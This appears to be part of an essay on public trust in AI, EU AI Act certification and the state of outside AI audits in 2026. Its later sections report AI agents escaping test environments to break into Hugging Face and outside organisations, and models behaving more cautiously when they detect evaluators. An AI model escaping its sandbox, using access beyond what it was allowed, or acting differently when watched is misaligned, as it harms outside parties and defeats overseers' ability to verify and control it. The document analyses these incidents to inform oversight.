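Experiments with imaginary products show little about where people's existing trust comes from. Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, using a survey led from Tampere University in Finland. In autumn 2024 they questioned 11,259 people who used AI tools or smart devices. They measured trust in AI, in the companies that develop it and in the social media giants with one question each, on a scale from 1 to 7.

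Average trust in AI ranged from 3.01 in Ireland to 4.55 in Brazil. Trust in AI developers was within 0.2 points of trust in AI in every country, while trust in the social media giants was always lower. The similar averages could mean that people draw little distinction between the technology and its makers, or that they judge the two separately and happen to reach similar scores.

In all twelve countries, people who felt that technology brought them closer to others had more trust in AI, its developers and the social media giants. The survey took place only once, so it is unclear whether the feeling or the trust came first. Cvetkovic and colleagues suggest that companies could increase trust by designing technology that fosters this sense of connection, but warn about excessive trust. A company could follow this advice without becoming more trustworthy. The survey did not ask about audits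 or certificates, so it cannot show whether evidence of good conduct would matter as much.

### What a trust score cannot show

Most of these studies measure what people say about their trust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* separates trust as an attitude from perceived trustworthiness, which is people's opinion of a system's qualities, and from trusting behaviour, such as following the system's advice. The three often diverge. Some people say they trust a system but never use it. In one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI less than humans for moral advice, but advice from either source changed their judgments by a similar amount.

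The choice of questions matters too. The review lists a dozen scales for measuring trust in AI, each with 3 to 40 questions. Both statements in the advertising study appear in older scales, but the one about liking to use the system comes from a group of questions on personal attachment. Neither statement covers people's willingness to risk harm by relying on the system, which is central to the usual definition of trust.

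A more basic problem is that a higher trust score may not be an improvement. The aim should be calibrated trust, which is trust in proportion to the evidence that it is deserved. Suppose half of all AI products are safe, and people's trust in each product is 50 out of 100. If a careless certifier labels every product, and trust rises to 59, the label would appear to work in a study. But people would be no better at telling safe products from dangerous ones, and would rely more on both. If a strict certifier labels only the safe half, trust in those products might rise to 59 while trust in the others falls to 41. The average would still be 50, so the label would appear to have failed in a study that looked only at the average, even though this is the label the public needs.

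The review warns that developers could use labels for "machine washing", much as companies use green labels to exaggerate what they do for the environment. To test whether people can resist this, researchers would need to give them systems of known quality, some with honest labels and some with misleading ones, and let them win or lose money by relying on each. Pfeuffer came closest by showing that trust falls when a grade is low. But the fridges and voice assistants in that experiment did not exist, so there was no true quality for the grades to match.

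## Outside audits and EU law in practice

Whatever the public thinks of a certificate, its value depends on who examines the developer, what they can access, what happens to a developer that fails the examination, and how much the public can see. The European Union now has detailed rules on all of this, but its first attempt left developers to check themselves.

### The 2019 ethics guidelines

That first attempt was the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group wrote after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines set seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability.

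The final chapter turns these requirements into a list of questions. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes the list as mainly for developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems). A developer that used the list had complete access to its own files, but faced no penalty for a wrong answer and did not have to publish any answers. The guidelines also say that outsiders should be able to audit systems that affect fundamental rights, but do not assign anyone to do it.

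### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turned many of these requirements into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Before selling such a system, its provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets EU requirements. In some cases this involves a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

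| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| AI for hiring, exams, credit scoring, welfare benefits or critical infrastructure | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied official technical standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a medical device | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law, often a notified body |

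Even products do not always need an outside assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, explains that if a product's own safety law lets the manufacturer rely on official standards instead of a notified body, adding high-risk AI does not remove that option.

A company could therefore approve its own software, like the tool Amazon abandoned, for sorting job applications. It would write the technical documentation, check the system against the Act and sign a declaration that the system complies. National regulators could later demand the documents and fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The public would see an entry in an EU database with the system's purpose and the signed declaration, but not the technical documentation.

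A provider can also decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk and is exempt from most of these duties. It must register the system and record its reasons, which regulators can ask to see. The 2026 amendments reduce the information it has to register, so the public will learn less about these systems.

Notified bodies have much better access than the public. They can examine the data a provider used to train and test its system and, if necessary, the model itself, and they can refuse or withdraw a certificate. But the provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, the same arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat.

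None of these high-risk duties applies yet. According to the National Law Review, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start, and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, 2026). The Parliament and Council blame late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment procedures. This is partly fair, because assessors without standards have little to measure a system against. But people whose job or loan applications go through these systems will wait another 16 months for the protection.

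### General-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must document a model's design, training, data, computing power and energy use, and give regulators this documentation on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They also need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, which is the only part of this material they have to publish.

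Providers of the most powerful models have extra duties under the Act. They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and they must reduce any serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not require them to hire an outside tester. Under a voluntary code of practice from 2025, signatories are expected to use independent evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a company has searched and found nobody qualified.

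Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines on the same scale as those for high-risk systems. These powers are close to the government-backed auditing that the 2020 report on verifiable claims listed as one option, and the Commission, unlike a private auditor, does not need the company to hire it again.

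The first test of these powers concerns two incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models.

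Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers, as Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The Commission may not have the authority to go much further. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to them. If the lawyers are right, EU law does not cover some of the riskiest things a developer does. Brundage and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that audits should cover a company's internal use of AI as well as the products it sells.

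### Objections to "trustworthy AI"

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the 2019 guidelines, attacked their central term, "trustworthy AI", as soon as they appeared. In a newspaper essay, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he argued that only people can be trustworthy, not machines. He regarded the term as a marketing story from industry, and complained that the group had watered down the "red lines" he had helped to draft, which would have ruled out uses such as autonomous weapons. He still thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

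Metzinger's objection supports focusing on developers, because a company with bad intentions can build a system that works perfectly. The best reply is that the guidelines also apply "trustworthy" to the people and processes around a system, so "trustworthy AI" may just be shorthand. That would be a good defence if someone else examined those people, but the guidelines leave them to assess themselves. Product testing is still necessary, because honest developers can build systems that fail.

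The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt object in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the Act treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. Standards bodies, regulators and often the provider decide what is acceptable, and the people the system affects may disagree. Someone might accept the error rate of a system that detects benefit fraud but still distrust the agency using it, perhaps because the agency ignores appeals. After reviewing research on trust in public-sector AI, Laux and colleagues conclude that the EU has oversold its ability to create trust, and that people's trust may not match what the systems deserve.

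This fits Kroeger's view that people judge the institutions behind a system. In the Act's defence, a law has to draw a line somewhere, and regulators can measure error rates more easily than whether a company deserves trust. A rule that keeps dangerous products off the market is useful even if nobody trusts the products that remain. But these arguments defend the Act only as a safety law, and the 2026 amendments repeat that it also aims to promote the "uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI".

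In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, Juan Durán and Giorgia Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus some extra factor. People rely on a bridge to hold them, but it does not betray them if it collapses. Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is, with goodwill as one candidate, and whether an AI system could have it. If it could not, even excellent evidence of a system's reliability would not make it trustworthy, and the extra factor would have to come from the people responsible for the system.

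So far this also supports a focus on developers, but the survey covers computational reliabilism, a view Durán has helped develop, which suggests this focus could be too narrow. On this view, people can be justified in relying on a system they cannot see into, without knowing the developer's motives, if the methods behind it usually give correct results. Tests and a good track record can help show that they do. This may be enough for many purposes, but a patient needs a diagnostic system to be accurate and also needs someone to answer for it if it is wrong. An audit that covered only the company's good character would not check the system's accuracy, and a product test would not show whether anyone will answer for its errors.

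### Outside evaluation in 2026

Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of leading AI models had no better access than ordinary users. The evaluators mainly tested what models could do and paid little attention to how companies made decisions about safety. Most evaluations described a model at one moment, and companies often updated their models without letting evaluators test them again. Evaluators who got special access usually worked under a confidential contract, and the developer had considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what the evaluators could publish.

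Some of this work was still valuable. British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

Developers' own disclosures do not make up for the shortage of outside checks. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100 for what they disclosed, down from 58 the year before. Its researchers had revised their questions, so the drop may partly reflect that change.

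The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much an outside evaluator can do when a company cooperates. OpenAI brought in METR, which published a detailed report in August 2026. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe the evidence as about 1,300 transcripts from the agents, including their reasoning, and 1.2 million file fragments from an unauthorised message board. This was far too much for a small team to read, so METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of roughly $400,000. METR warned in the report that these agents were often unreliable. It also repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text it could process, which went from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute. OpenAI, the company under investigation, therefore controlled both the evidence and the speed at which METR could study it.

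In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to verify that the companies were slowing development. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. As Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, critics doubted that the evaluators would stay independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, warned that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff find it hard to criticise them. He also thinks auditors need access to people more than documents, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Auditors will find it hard to get enough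 contact with staff without becoming friends with them.

Models can also complicate an audit, because they may behave better with an auditor they can identify than with the public. Researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the user's identity. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab, though the effects were small on average.

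In December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract. The pledges may make auditing much more common, but each company will still be hiring its own auditor.

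### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors who need access to employees also need those employees to feel free to talk to them. By early October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some of the information allegedly shared may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

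ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. Korbak said the company told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter, the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

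Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Auditing depends on confidentiality, and a company that lets auditors see its secrets has to be able to discipline staff who mishandle them. But if employees believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will say less, even if the company's reasons in this case were sound. Clear written rules about what staff may tell evaluators would help, as would an independent body to hear disputes. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers as part of the most demanding audits, but this case suggests that simpler audits need them too.

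### Trusting the auditor

A sceptic could object that these arrangements only move the need for trust from the developer to the auditor, and then to whoever supervises the auditor. The usual reply is that others can hold auditors to account without every citizen checking their work, as long as somebody has the means to discover a false report and a reason to expose it.

The EU already uses outside audits for medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while its outside auditor, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland, certified its quality controls. The company knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French regulators uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. A Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021, more than a decade too late to protect the patients.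 EU law now requires unannounced inspections of device makers.

The AI Act has similar safeguards. Notified bodies must be independent of the providers they assess and carry liability insurance, and authorities can fine them or withdraw their approval. But these rules do little for systems that providers assess themselves and do not cover the private evaluators that examine leading developers. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* still called for a body to accredit such evaluators and fund them independently.

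Penalties for auditors can also backfire. An AI company has far more money than a typical evaluator and could sue over a critical report. Brundage and colleagues warn that small auditors may respond by turning down the riskiest systems, which most need an audit. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow recognised practices. If lawmakers make that protection too broad, though, it will also shield careless auditors.

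The reply is most convincing when a second team can repeat the work, as in Gujarat. METR's openness about its unreliable AI agents gives readers a reason to be cautious about its findings, but another team could not recheck them without OpenAI's transcripts, and for now OpenAI decides who sees those. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access as the first. The Commission could use its power to appoint experts in a similar way, at least for models on the European market.
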